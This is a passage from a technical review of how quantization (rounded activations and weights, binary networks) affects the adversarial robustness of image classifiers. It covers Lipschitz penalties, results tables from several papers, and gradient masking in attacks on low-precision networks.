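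Batch normalization, which follows each convolution in the networks of Lin and colleagues, weakens the constraint further. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and multiplies by a learned factor γ. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) shows that the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation across channels. For example, a channel with γ = 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies perturbations by ten.

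Batch normalization also cancels the scale of the weights. Halving every weight of a convolution halves its output and that output's standard deviation, so the normalized result is unchanged. The same function can therefore come from weights with a spectral norm of 1 or 100. The penalty can still alter the function by making the singular values more even, but shrinking them all together has no effect unless something also limits γ. The 2018 paper constrains γ for this reason, but Lin and colleagues describe no such constraint.

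Strictly enforcing a limit on the Lipschitz constant is difficult. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks tended to diverge or fail to train at all when their batch normalization layers had a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so it uses an adjustable upper limit instead.

### Rounding has no Lipschitz constant

The product in the bound has to cover every layer, including the quantizer. With 4-bit activations between 0 and 6, the step Δ is 0.4 and the first rounding threshold is at 0.2. The activations 0.19 and 0.21 are 0.02 apart but round to 0 and 0.4, so rounding multiplies their distance by 20. For 0.1999 and 0.2001, it multiplies the distance by 2,000. This ratio grows without limit as the two activations approach the threshold from opposite sides, so the quantizer has no finite Lipschitz constant. The product bound for the quantized network is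 therefore infinite, even if the other layers have small Lipschitz constants.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) describes the same obstacle for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which also rounds. A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for the rounding errors, because rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the unrounded network and bounds the effect of rounding separately. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) likewise treats each activation quantizer as an extra perturbation at its layer.

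Applying this approach to Defensive Quantization gives the recurrence from the previous section with k = 1. The original perturbation does not grow, but the rounding terms remain. For a layer with 160 channels of 32 × 32 activations, as in the first part of the Wide ResNet, a single rounding at 4 bits can add up to 162 to the Euclidean distance, while the perturbation in the image is at most 1.74, as calculated below. This worst case is very unlikely, but a Lipschitz constant of 1 does not rule it out.

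Whether rounding removes a small perturbation depends on how far the activations lie from the quantization thresholds, and making the network non-expansive does not increase that distance.

### How small is a perturbation of 8?

The penalty controls Euclidean distance, but the attacks limit the change to each pixel. When pixels are scaled from 0–255 to 0–1, the budget of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and an attack such as FGSM changes nearly all of them by the full budget, so the perturbation has a Euclidean length of about (8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74.

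In a truly non-expansive network without rounding, such a perturbation could change the difference between two logits by up to √2 · 1.74 ≈ 2.46. The classification is guaranteed to stay correct only if the correct class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than 2.46. Murray's experiments with Lipschitz certificates on CIFAR-10 used a Euclidean radius of 0.141, less than a twelfth of 1.74.

Robustness depends as much on the margin between the largest logit and the second largest as on the Lipschitz constant. Dividing all of a network's logits by 1,000 reduces its Lipschitz constant a thousandfold, but every adversarial example still works because the largest logit stays the largest. A small constant helps only if training keeps the margin large enough.

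Networks that meet such conditions have a provable lower bound on robust accuracy. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training Lipschitz-constrained networks, explains that accuracy under attack gives an upper bound, so the true value lies between the two. Lin and colleagues provide no certificates, so their evidence for robustness comes from attacks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues trained Wide ResNets with three strengths of the penalty and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 8. Every network with the penalty had a clean accuracy between 95.1% and 95.9% at every bit width.

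| Training | Full precision, under FGSM | 4-bit activations, under FGSM | Best quantized network, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 39.3% | 19.0% | 30.2% (5 bits) |
| β = 0.0003 | 41.8% | 39.8% | 43.2% (1 bit) |
| β = 0.0006 | 45.7% | 43.9% | 48.3% (1 bit) |
| β = 0.001 | 49.1% | 49.8% | 51.8% (5 bits) |

At 4 bits, the strongest of these penalties raises accuracy from 19.0% to 49.8%, which is higher than that of the ordinary full-precision network. Nearly all of this gain comes from the penalty, since the full-precision network trained with it reaches 49.1%. Rounding to 4 bits adds the other 0.7 points, though it lowers accuracy by about two points with the two weaker penalties.

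The largest gain from rounding at any bit width is 2.7 points, which Lin and colleagues obtain by comparing the best of five quantized networks with a single full-precision one. This comparison favours quantization even if rounding has no effect. Of the 15 quantized networks trained with the penalty, eight did better than their full-precision counterpart and seven did worse. In theory, coarser rounding should remove larger perturbations, but at β = 0.001 the 5-bit network did best. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

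In a separate study of 4-bit networks, accuracy under attack rose with β, peaked at β = 0.002 and then slowly declined. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the penalty becoming strong enough to interfere with training.

In the 1-bit networks, even the weakest penalty also raises clean accuracy from 42.0% to 95.2%, slightly above that of the ordinary full-precision network. Lin and colleagues suggest that the penalty narrows the range of the activations so that they fit within the quantizer's limits. To support this, they trained 4-bit ResNets with activations clipped at 1 and at 6. Ordinary training gave accuracies of 93.49% and 94.41%, while Defensive Quantization gave 95.14% and 95.09%.

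This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 1-bit case. If the quantizer covers the range from 0 to 6, a single bit leaves only the levels 0 and 6, and every activation below 3 becomes zero. A narrower range of activations would erase more of the signal. Whatever the reason, the penalty makes these networks much easier to train, and easier training must account for some of the improvement under attack at very low bit widths.

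The weighted averages in the residual blocks may also have contributed. Lin and colleagues used them together with orthogonality and did not separate the two effects. Cisse and colleagues tested orthogonality with and without weighted averages, on Wide ResNets without adversarial training. Under their largest FGSM perturbations on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.21% for the ordinary network, 61.38% with orthogonality alone, and 69.10% with both changes. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-100.

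*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) independently supports the idea that Lipschitz control helps at full precision. It compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with similar clean accuracy. The constrained network's accuracy fell more gradually as the perturbation grew, and fooling it took larger perturbations.

### Stronger attacks

Lin and colleagues also tested their method against ten-step PGD at ε = 8 and against transfer attacks crafted on a separately trained VGG-16. They used 1-bit activations and β = 0.002, the setting they considered most robust, and tested normally trained networks and two kinds of adversarially trained ones. In the table, R+FGSM is FGSM preceded by a random step.

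| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | White-box PGD, ε = 8 | Transfer PGD, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.8% | 1% | 64% |
| Normal, with Defensive Quantization | 95.9% | 4% | 50% |
| Adversarial (R+FGSM) | 91.6% | 43% | 91% |
| Adversarial (R+FGSM), with Defensive Quantization | 94.0% | 50% | 92% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.6% | 44% | 83% |
| Adversarial (PGD), with Defensive Quantization | 87.5% | 50% | 86% |

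Without adversarial training, the method provides almost no protection. The normally trained network improves from 39% to 53% under FGSM, but only from 1% to 4% under PGD. The FGSM results in the previous table are therefore weak evidence of whether an image within the budget can fool the network.

Transfer attacks on the normally trained network become more effective. Accuracy under transferred PGD examples falls from 64% to 50% at ε = 8, and from 42% to 27% at ε = 16. Under transferred FGSM examples it falls from 63% to 59% at ε = 8. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that the method consistently improves robustness to transfer attacks and shows no sign of gradient masking. Their other CIFAR-10 comparisons at ε = 8 show small gains or no meaningful change, as do those on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. But when a network becomes more robust to one-step attacks computed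 from its own gradients and less robust to examples from another network, there is some reason to suspect masking. The evidence is mixed, because white-box PGD remains far more effective than the transfer attack, as expected when gradients are usable.

The results with adversarial training are more convincing. White-box accuracy rises by six or seven points, clean accuracy also rises, and transfer attacks become slightly less effective. On SVHN, the R+FGSM network's accuracy under PGD at ε = 8 rises from 30% to 47%.

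It is unclear how much of this gain in robustness comes from rounding. Each comparison is between a network with both 1-bit activations and the penalty and a network with neither, and the paper gives no figures for adversarial training with the penalty at full precision. The penalty is the more likely cause, since the paper's 2-bit adversarially trained network without it was slightly less robust than the full-precision version.

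Earlier results for the regularizer itself are less favourable. In experiments by Cisse and colleagues, adding Parseval training to adversarial training lowered accuracy under the largest perturbations they tested, from 84.87% to 84.53% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.78% to 39.56% on CIFAR-100. They used only FGSM, so this evidence is no stronger than that of Lin and colleagues, but it shows that combining the two techniques does not always improve robustness.

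Ten steps of PGD is a weak test by current standards, and the 50% could fall by several points under AutoAttack, which did not exist when Lin and colleagues published their paper in 2019. They rounded the activations but left the weights in floating point, so the method does not shrink the stored model, and the experiments do not test how rounded weights affect robustness.

### Binary weights

Weights that can only be +1 or −1 are harder to regularize. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tried spectral normalization on binary networks in *Lipschitz Continuity Retained Binary Neural Network* and found that it failed. They blame the extreme sparsity of binary weight matrices, which they say makes the computation of singular values collapse. But a matrix of +1s and −1s contains no zeros, and its singular values are no harder to compute than any other matrix's.

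A better explanation may lie in how binarization works. During training, a binary network keeps a hidden full-precision copy of its weights and uses only their signs in the forward pass. Normalizing the hidden weights divides them by a positive number, which does not change their signs, so the binary network stays the same. Normalizing the weights after binarization does change their scale, but a batch normalization layer cancels the change.

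A binary matrix also cannot have a spectral norm near 1. The squared singular values of a 64 × 576 matrix of +1s and −1s sum to 64 · 576, the number of entries. At most 64 of them are nonzero, so the largest singular value is at least √576 = 24. The norm is 24 if the rows are orthogonal and 192 if they are all identical up to sign. Training can move the norm within this range by changing signs, but it cannot shrink the weights.

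Shang and colleagues therefore gave up the target of 1. They train each binary layer to stretch its input about as much as the corresponding layer with full-precision weights does. Instead of working from the weights, they estimate the spectral norm from a batch of activations. If A_(k−1) and A_k contain a layer's inputs and outputs, with one column per image, they form the retention matrix

RM_k = (A_(k−1)ᵀ A_k)ᵀ (A_(k−1)ᵀ A_k)

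and find its largest eigenvalue with five steps of power iteration. They do this for the binary layer (B) and for its full-precision counterpart (F), and penalise the mismatch:

L_Lip = Σ_k [ (‖RM_k,B‖ / ‖RM_k,F‖ − 1) · β^(k−L) ]²

Here L is the number of layers, and β > 1 gives later layers more weight. This β is unrelated to the β of Lin and colleagues. The total loss is L_CE + (λ/2) L_Lip.

The derivation of the estimate assumes that A_(k−1)A_(k−1)ᵀ is the identity matrix, which is impossible when the batch contains fewer images than the layer has inputs. The batches held 128 images on CIFAR-10 and 256 on ImageNet, while most layers of these networks have thousands of inputs, so the assumption fails in most layers. Shang and colleagues argue that the activations of different images are nearly perpendicular, and plot correlations that support this, but that does not make the matrix the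 identity. The retention matrix therefore reflects how a layer stretches the activations of ordinary images. Attackers look for directions that ordinary images rarely take, and the penalty may miss these.

They also assign a Lipschitz constant to the sign function, arguing that training replaces its derivative with that of a smooth approximation. But that constant applies to the approximation, not to the sign function itself, which jumps at zero just as a quantizer jumps at its thresholds.

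The method modestly improves the accuracy of binary networks. The networks in this table have binary weights and activations. Shang and colleagues added their penalty to the existing binarization methods IR-Net and ReActNet.

| Dataset and network | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 with IR-Net | 85.5% | 86.0% | 91.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 with IR-Net | 58.1% | 59.6% | 69.6% |
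| ImageNet, ReActNet | 69.4% | 69.8% | not given |

Training takes about 20% longer, but the finished network runs at the same speed.

Their robustness claims concern natural corruption. They tested at the highest severity of ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet photographs. The mean corruption error fell from 89.2% to 84.9% for IR-Net and from 87.5% to 84.8% for another method, RBNN. They ran no adversarial attacks. Xiao and colleagues found that lowering the bit width moved accuracy on corrupted images and accuracy under attack in opposite directions, so the improvement on ImageNet-C is not evidence of adversarial robustness.

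### Quantized networks in 2026

Recent work has turned to the weights. In *Fitting Is Not Enough*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how sensitive LLaMA-2-7B is to small changes in its input after its weights have been rounded. They used the average length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which indicates the local slope around real text. The product bound is too loose for this purpose. At 3 bits, the loss had barely changed from the original model's, but the gradients were noticeably larger, and they grew sharply as the bit width fell further.

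Post-training quantization normally chooses rounded weights Ŵ to preserve a layer's output, by minimising the difference between WX and ŴX for sample inputs X. Xu, Han and their co-authors also minimised the difference between WᵀG and ŴᵀG, where G is the gradient that reaches the layer from above, to preserve the layer's sensitivity. Adding this term raised average accuracy on nine language tasks from 46.03% to 46.67%, compared with 62.01% for the 16-bit model. They evaluated language quality, not resistance to attack, but the measurement is still relevant to image classifiers because it shows that rounding weights can make a network more sensitive with little sign of this in its ordinary performance.

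A guarantee is possible for some architectures. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) concerns networks that compute their output as the fixed point of a repeated layer. A condition on the weights ensures that exactly one fixed point exists, and the original network satisfies this condition with some margin m. If ΔW is the error from rounding the weights, the quantized network keeps its unique fixed point whenever

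‖ΔW‖₂ < m

and the change in its Lipschitz constant is bounded too. The experiments tested this threshold on a single-layer MNIST network at 3 to 32 bits. The guarantee covers rounded weights only. With rounded activations, the network would have no finite Lipschitz constant to bound.

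## What rounding the weights does to an adversarially trained network

Rounding a network's weights changes the function that training produced, even on unaltered images, but unlike rounding the activations, it adds no jumps to the output. The risk for an adversarially trained network is that it resists attacks only with the exact weights that training found.

### The error matrix

Let W be a layer's weight matrix and W + ΔW the matrix after rounding, so that ΔW holds the rounding error of every weight. (ΔW is a single symbol here, not the step Δ times W.) On an input z, rounding shifts the layer's output by ΔW·z, and the spectral norm of ΔW limits the size of the shift:

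‖ΔW·z‖₂ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ · ‖z‖₂

*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (Song, Fallon and Li, 2020) uses this norm to measure how much a layer loses to rounding, because the norm does not depend on the input.

For example, take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and a step of 0.5:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9, 0.4 | −0.3, 0.7 |
| W + ΔW | 1.0, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
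| ΔW | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.2, −0.2 |

The spectral norm of ΔW is √0.1 ≈ 0.316. The input (1, 1) has length 1.414, and rounding shifts its output by (0.2, −0.4). This shift has length 0.447, the largest that the spectral norm allows for an input of that length. Rounding does not change the output for (1, −1), which has the same length. If the two outputs are logits, rounding can also change the predicted class. For the input (0.2, 1), the logits are 0.58 and 0.64 before rounding and 0.70 and 0.40 after it, so the prediction changes from the second class to the first.

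In large layers the errors partly cancel. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues, 2020) plots the rounding errors of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which are spread evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. A 64 × 576 matrix of independent errors with this distribution has a spectral norm of about 9Δ, compared with 96Δ if every error were +Δ/2.

Now suppose that an attacker also shifts the layer's input by Δz. Compared with the original layer on the clean input, the output changes by

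(W + ΔW)(z + Δz) − Wz = WΔz + ΔW·z + ΔW·Δz

The first term comes from the attack and the second from rounding. Song and colleagues drop the third because it is much smaller than the others, but it is the only term that describes how rounding changes the layer's response to the attack. If it is negligible, rounding the weights of a single layer hardly affects how far an attacker can push the output. The harm comes instead from rounding shifting the output even without an attack, which can reduce the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival.

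### Adversarially trained networks at 3 bits

Song and colleagues studied a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and a wide ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10. They rounded the weights to 3 bits, with evenly spaced levels, and left the activations in floating point. They compared ordinary training, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, and feedback learning, a retraining method described below.

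| Dataset and training | Clean, full precision | Clean, 3-bit weights | PGD, full precision | PGD, 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.17% | 98.97% | 4.38% | 2.63% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.40% | 42.69% | 97.77% | 33.78% |
| MNIST, feedback learning | 99.17% | 98.99% | 39.92% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.00% | 47.92% | 2.20% | 11.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 87.27% | 19.84% | 66.80% | 17.90% |
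| CIFAR-10, feedback learning | 93.77% | 90.14% | 4.00% | 5.90% |

On MNIST, rounding the weights lowered clean accuracy by 56 percentage points for the adversarially trained network and 0.2 points for the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, the drops were 67 and 47 points, respectively. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, also fell, from 94.51% to 25.56% on MNIST and from 54.20% to 15.80% on CIFAR-10.

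The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about robustness because the rounded network classifies only 19.84% of clean images correctly, which leaves PGD few correct classifications to change. Its accuracy on attacked images is 17.90%. The attacks on CIFAR-10 were also fairly mild. The full-precision network's 66.80% is far above the 44.04% that RobustBench gives for the defence of Madry and colleagues at ε = 8. On MNIST, robustness fell too. PGD makes the rounded network misclassify about a fifth of the images that it would otherwise get right, compared with under 1% before rounding.

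### Two remedies

The first remedy, boundary-based retraining, uses the procedure that Song, Wang and Li (2019) introduced in *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It takes an ordinarily trained network, moves away from a training image in random directions until the predicted class changes, and records the distance as the margin in each direction. It then takes points at 1.5 to 2 times the margin in the 40 directions with the smallest margins, and gives them the image's original label. Retraining on these points along with the original images should push the boundary outwards. Classes rated vulnerable contribute 150 images each, and the most robust classes contribute 20.

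The retrained CIFAR-10 network lost less than four points of clean accuracy at 3 bits, which is a large improvement, but its accuracy under PGD was only 5.90%. The random directions probably explain this, since they train the network to tolerate noise rather than attacks. At full precision, feedback learning raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 21.4% to 79.1%, but accuracy under PGD only from 2.2% to 4.0%.

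Song and colleagues get much higher figures by also passing the weights of the last layers through a logarithmic curve:

F(w) = sign(w) · ln(1 + 255|w|) / ln 256

With this addition, the rounded CIFAR-10 network keeps 86.9% accuracy under PGD, but this is not evidence of real robustness, because the Carlini–Wagner attack still reduces accuracy to 23.1%. The paper describes the curve as a gradient-masking method. The curve turns a weight of 0.01 into 0.23, which probably inflates the logits until the loss is nearly flat and PGD has no useful gradient.

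The second remedy changes the quantizer rather than the trained weights. In a 2021 follow-up, Song and other co-authors used the Lipschitz constant of ΔW to choose each layer's quantization parameters. One such parameter, the range, can greatly affect ‖ΔW‖₂. Suppose a 64 × 576 layer has one weight of 0.6 and the rest are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. Seven levels from −0.6 to 0.6 are 0.2 apart, so every weight except the outlier rounds to zero, and ‖ΔW‖₂ is about 1.85. Seven levels from −0.3 to 0.3 clip the outlier to half its value but round the other weights more finely, which reduces ‖ΔW‖₂ to about 0.92.

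The follow-up reports that, with carefully chosen settings, adversarially trained networks recovered the robustness of their full-precision versions. If so, much of the collapse at 3 bits came from a poor choice of quantizer.

### Does adversarial training leave no room for rounding?

Song and colleagues had proposed a different explanation in 2020, that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to accommodate adversarial examples, but rounding then moves it again, which the training did not account for. They tested this by comparing ‖ΔW‖₂ across networks, treating values above 1 as a sign that a layer amplifies the rounding error.

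The measurements fit on MNIST, where the adversarially trained network has the largest values, but mostly don't fit on CIFAR-10. There, Song and colleagues measured the last two residual blocks and the final layer. The feedback-learning network has the largest values in the residual blocks, yet it loses the least accuracy. The adversarially trained network stands out only in the final layer, with a value above 2. Song and colleagues infer that the last layer matters most, but this doesn't explain the ordinary network's 47-point loss.

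A fixed threshold of 1 is also hard to justify. Multiplying a layer's weights and quantization step by ten multiplies ‖ΔW‖₂ by ten, but a following batch normalization layer cancels the effect on the network's output. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports the same problem with a common measure of how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Scaling a network up reduced the measure from 1,990 to 505, and scaling it down raised the measure to 7,936, with no effect on robustness.

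They therefore limited each layer's perturbation to a fraction ξ of the length of that layer's weight vector and measured how much the loss on adversarial examples rose. They could use ξ as large as 0.5 in random directions, but in the worst directions even 0.005 raised the loss quickly. For weights with a bell-shaped distribution and evenly spaced levels that cover four standard deviations on either side of zero, rounding corresponds to a ξ of about 0.33 at 3 bits, 0.15 at 4 bits and 0.009 at 8 bits. Rounding errors are closer to random perturbations than to worst-case ones, so an adversarially trained network could plausibly remain robust when its weights are rounded to 4 bits.

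*Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-20's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.43% to 47.84% after post-training quantization to W4A4. Its clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points, compared with 4.2 for an ordinary ResNet-20, so adversarial training seems to have made rounding less harmful here.

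The two experiments differ in several ways, and no one has varied these differences one at a time. Li and colleagues used one more bit, which roughly halves the rounding error. Their quantizer also places its levels more densely where most of the values lie, so a few outliers do less damage. Both groups attacked with PGD, and the rounded activations in the ResNet-20 may have weakened the attack by masking gradients. But gradient masking cannot affect clean accuracy, where the two results conflict just as sharply. The quantizer and the extra bit are the most likely causes of the conflict, especially since the 2021 follow-up recovered robustness by changing quantization settings. At 2 bits, Li and colleagues' procedure failed for both kinds of network.

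The architectures also differ, and the training runs may have mattered. Stutz and colleagues found that the loss becomes more sensitive to weight changes late in adversarial training, when robustness to attacks on test images is already declining. They also found that networks trained with more robust variants of adversarial training tend to be less sensitive. For language models, *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that changing the learning rate or averaging the weights of several checkpoints is enough to change how much rounding degrades the model. Two adversarially trained networks can therefore differ widely in how well they tolerate rounding to 3 or 4 bits.

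### Penalising the gradient

Alizadeh and colleagues prepare a network for rounding during training, without simulating any particular bit width. They treat rounding as a perturbation Δw of the weights in which no entry exceeds some limit r, such as half a step. To first order, the loss becomes

L(w + Δw) ≈ L(w) + ⟨Δw, ∇_w L⟩

The last term is largest when every weight moves by r in the direction that raises the loss, so that Δw = r · sign(∇_w L). The loss then rises by r · ‖∇_w L‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Alizadeh and colleagues add a multiple of this norm to the training loss, with a matching term for the activations. A smaller gradient norm reduces the worst-case first-order increase in the loss at every bit width.

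This is the same calculation as for FGSM, with weights in place of pixels. To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁, so penalising the ℓ1 norm of the pixel gradient is a first-order defence against ℓ∞ attacks. But the similarity is only formal, because a small weight gradient does not guarantee a small pixel gradient.

An attacker also chooses every sign, while rounding errors are close to random. If all of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 had gradients of equal size, the worst case would be about 5,700 times the typical first-order change from evenly spread errors. For random errors, the ℓ2 norm of the gradient determines the typical change, so an ℓ2 penalty might seem the better choice. The clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 favour ℓ1:

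| Training | VGG-like, full precision | VGG-like, W4A4 | ResNet-18, full precision | ResNet-18, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.49% | 11.47% | 93.54% | 83.98% |
| Defensive Quantization | 91.51% | 30.86% | 92.46% | 82.47% |
| ℓ2 gradient penalty | 91.88% | 63.93% | 93.31% | 83.82% |
| ℓ1 gradient penalty | 92.63% | 85.99% | 93.36% | 87.62% |
| Quantization-aware fine-tuning at W4A4 | not given | 89.79% | not given | 89.98% |

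Fine-tuning for the target bit width still works best, but the result doesn't carry over to other widths. A VGG-like network fine-tuned with 8-bit weights and 4-bit activations drops to 32.83% accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4). On ImageNet, the ℓ1 penalty left a ResNet-18 with 0.22% accuracy at W4A4. A stronger penalty raised this to 55.32%, but lowered full-precision accuracy from 69.70% to 64.02%. The penalty also slows training because it requires gradients of gradients. One pass over CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 took three and a half minutes instead of 24 seconds, so Alizadeh and colleagues applied the penalty only in the last 15 passes or during fine-tuning.

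They ran no adversarial attacks. The natural extension to an adversarially trained network would be to penalise the weight gradient of the loss on adversarial examples, which would target the sensitivity that Stutz and colleagues measured.

### How far the decision boundary moves

Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, measured the movement of the boundary directly. Let g(x) be the gap between the logits of two classes, so that the boundary between them lies where g = 0. If g_Q is the same gap after rounding, the distance ρ from an image to the boundary and the boundary's displacement d are approximately

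ρ = |g(x)| / ‖∇ₓg(x)‖₂

d ≈ −(g_Q(x) − g(x)) / ‖∇ₓg(x)‖₂

If the gap is 1.0 and its gradient has length 5, the boundary is 0.2 away. If rounding then reduces the gap to 0.7, the boundary moves 0.06 closer. The predicted class stays the same, but an attacker now needs a perturbation of only 0.14 to reach the boundary. Rounding cannot change the predicted class if it changes no logit by more than η and the top logit leads every other by more than 2η.

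In a small network for handwritten digits, the median displacement was 0.002 with 8-bit weights, 0.029 at 4 bits and 0.195 at 2 bits. Before rounding, a tenth of the images lay within about 0.18 of the boundary. Accuracy was 97.6% at full precision and 97.3% at 4 bits, but fell sharply to 87.8% at 2 bits, where the median displacement exceeded that distance.

Kiselev then rounded the weights of a small residual network, trained on all of CIFAR-10, to 6 bits. Averaged over three runs, accuracy fell by only 0.29 points from 70.0%, but 5.3% of the decisions changed. Among the fifth of the test images with the smallest gap between their top two logits, 24.5% changed. This group accounts for about 4.9 of the 5.3 points, and outside it about one decision in 200 changed. Accuracy barely fell because some changes corrected errors and others replaced one wrong class with another.

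These figures measure agreement with the original network, not adversarial robustness. Kiselev trained the networks in the ordinary way and did not attack them. A rounded network could disagree with its original on many images and still be as robust, or agree on nearly all of them but with smaller margins. Rounding can also lower accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images while barely changing it on familiar ones. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that rounding the weights of DeiT vision transformers to 4 bits lowered accuracy by less than one point on ImageNet, but by more than four points on sketches for one of the models.

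Changing the bit width moves the decision boundary, which may explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks transfer poorly between bit widths. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) found in *2-in-1 Accelerator* that adversarial examples crafted for a PreActResNet-18 at one precision were less effective against the same network at another. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) describes the same effect after post-training quantization. Many adversarial examples probably lie just beyond the boundary of the network that the attacker used, so a small shift in the boundary can put them back on the correct side. This does not protect a network that always runs at one known bit width, because the attacker can craft the examples at that width. When Fu and colleagues trained and attacked at the same low precision, robust accuracy fell noticeably.

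## Apparent robustness from uninformative gradients

Several papers report that networks with very few bits seem harder to attack than full-precision ones, the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found. Most of these results come from attacks that follow the gradient. In many low-precision networks that gradient is useless, so an attack can fail even when an image lies close to the decision boundary.

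### Binary networks on MNIST

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) made an early case for low precision in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, keeping the first layer in floating point and restricting the hidden layers' weights and activations to +1 or −1. In one version, they also multiplied the hidden activations by a small learned scalar to offset the large values that binarization produces.

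These are the accuracies of their largest MNIST networks under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 on a 0 to 1 scale. For the transfer attack, they trained a small substitute network to reproduce the target's outputs and used it to craft the adversarial examples.

| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box FGSM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 98.9% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 97.7% | 78% | 39% |
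| Binary with learned scalar | 98.8% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network appears far more robust than the other two under the white-box attack. But the transfer attack halves its accuracy, leaving it the worst of the three. The learned scalar removes the white-box advantage completely, although the weights are still binary.

Galloway and colleagues suspected two kinds of gradient masking, one from large logits and one from discontinuity. The logits in their 64-filter network were about four times as large as in the full-precision or scaled versions, which saturates the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. To examine discontinuity, they trained a tiny network with one binary layer to compute the logical AND of two inputs. It learned a reasonable decision boundary, but its derivative was full of sharp edges and peaks.

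The 2017 experiments still showed an advantage for binary networks against the Carlini–Wagner attack. After 1,000 steps, a binary network kept 19% accuracy, while full-precision networks had none. A version with one layer's weights redrawn at random on every forward pass kept 38%. Lin and colleagues objected that random weights also mask the gradient, because the attacker sees a different one at every step. Attackers usually get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues describe, but the 2017 experiments do not include that attack.

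### When the softmax saturates

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, traced the problem to the chain rule. The image affects the loss only through the logits, so the gradient with respect to the pixels is a product of two factors:

∇ₓℓ = ψ · J

J is the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each logit changes with each pixel. The error signal ψ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For the usual cross-entropy loss it is

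ψ = p − y

where p contains the softmax probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. If either factor vanishes, the attack has nothing to follow.

If a two-class classifier outputs logits of 6 and 1, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007, so ψ = (−0.007, 0.007). The small size of ψ does not matter, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry. If the logits are instead 150 and 30, the second probability is e⁻¹²⁰, or about 10⁻⁵², which is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit floating point can store. The computer therefore records the probabilities as exactly 1 and 0, and ψ = (0, 0). Every gradient entry is then zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

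The problem begins well before that. When the logits differ by 20, the first probability already rounds to 1, while the second is still 2 × 10⁻⁹. The attack's updates are then directed only at raising the wrong logit, without accounting for their effect on the correct one.

The remedy is to multiply all logits by a positive number β before computing the loss. With β = 1/60, the logits 150 and 30 become 2.5 and 0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and ψ = (−0.12, 0.12). The scaling doesn't change any prediction, so any adversarial example found this way also fools the original network.

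β can also be too small. As it approaches zero, all classes become equally probable, and the attack pushes towards every wrong class at once instead of the nearest. On an adversarially trained full-precision ResNet-18, fixing β at 0.1 raised accuracy under PGD from 48.7% to 61.3%, which means that it weakened the attack. Gupta and Ajanthan therefore choose β in one of two ways. The simpler one sets it to the inverse of the mean singular value of J, subject to a limit that keeps the correct class's probability at least 0.01 below 1. For two logits, the limit is ln 99 divided by the gap, or 0.038 for a gap of 120. The other picks β separately for each image, to maximise the second derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels.

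Saturation can also happen at full precision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained on voting data whose outputs were exactly 1 and 0, so their gradients were zero. Changing the attacker's loss solved the problem there too.

### Undefended networks that seemed to resist

Gupta and Ajanthan trained networks on CIFAR-10 with no defence and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8. They binarized every layer, including the first and last.

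| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD, 20 random restarts | PGD, rescaled logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% | 0.00% |
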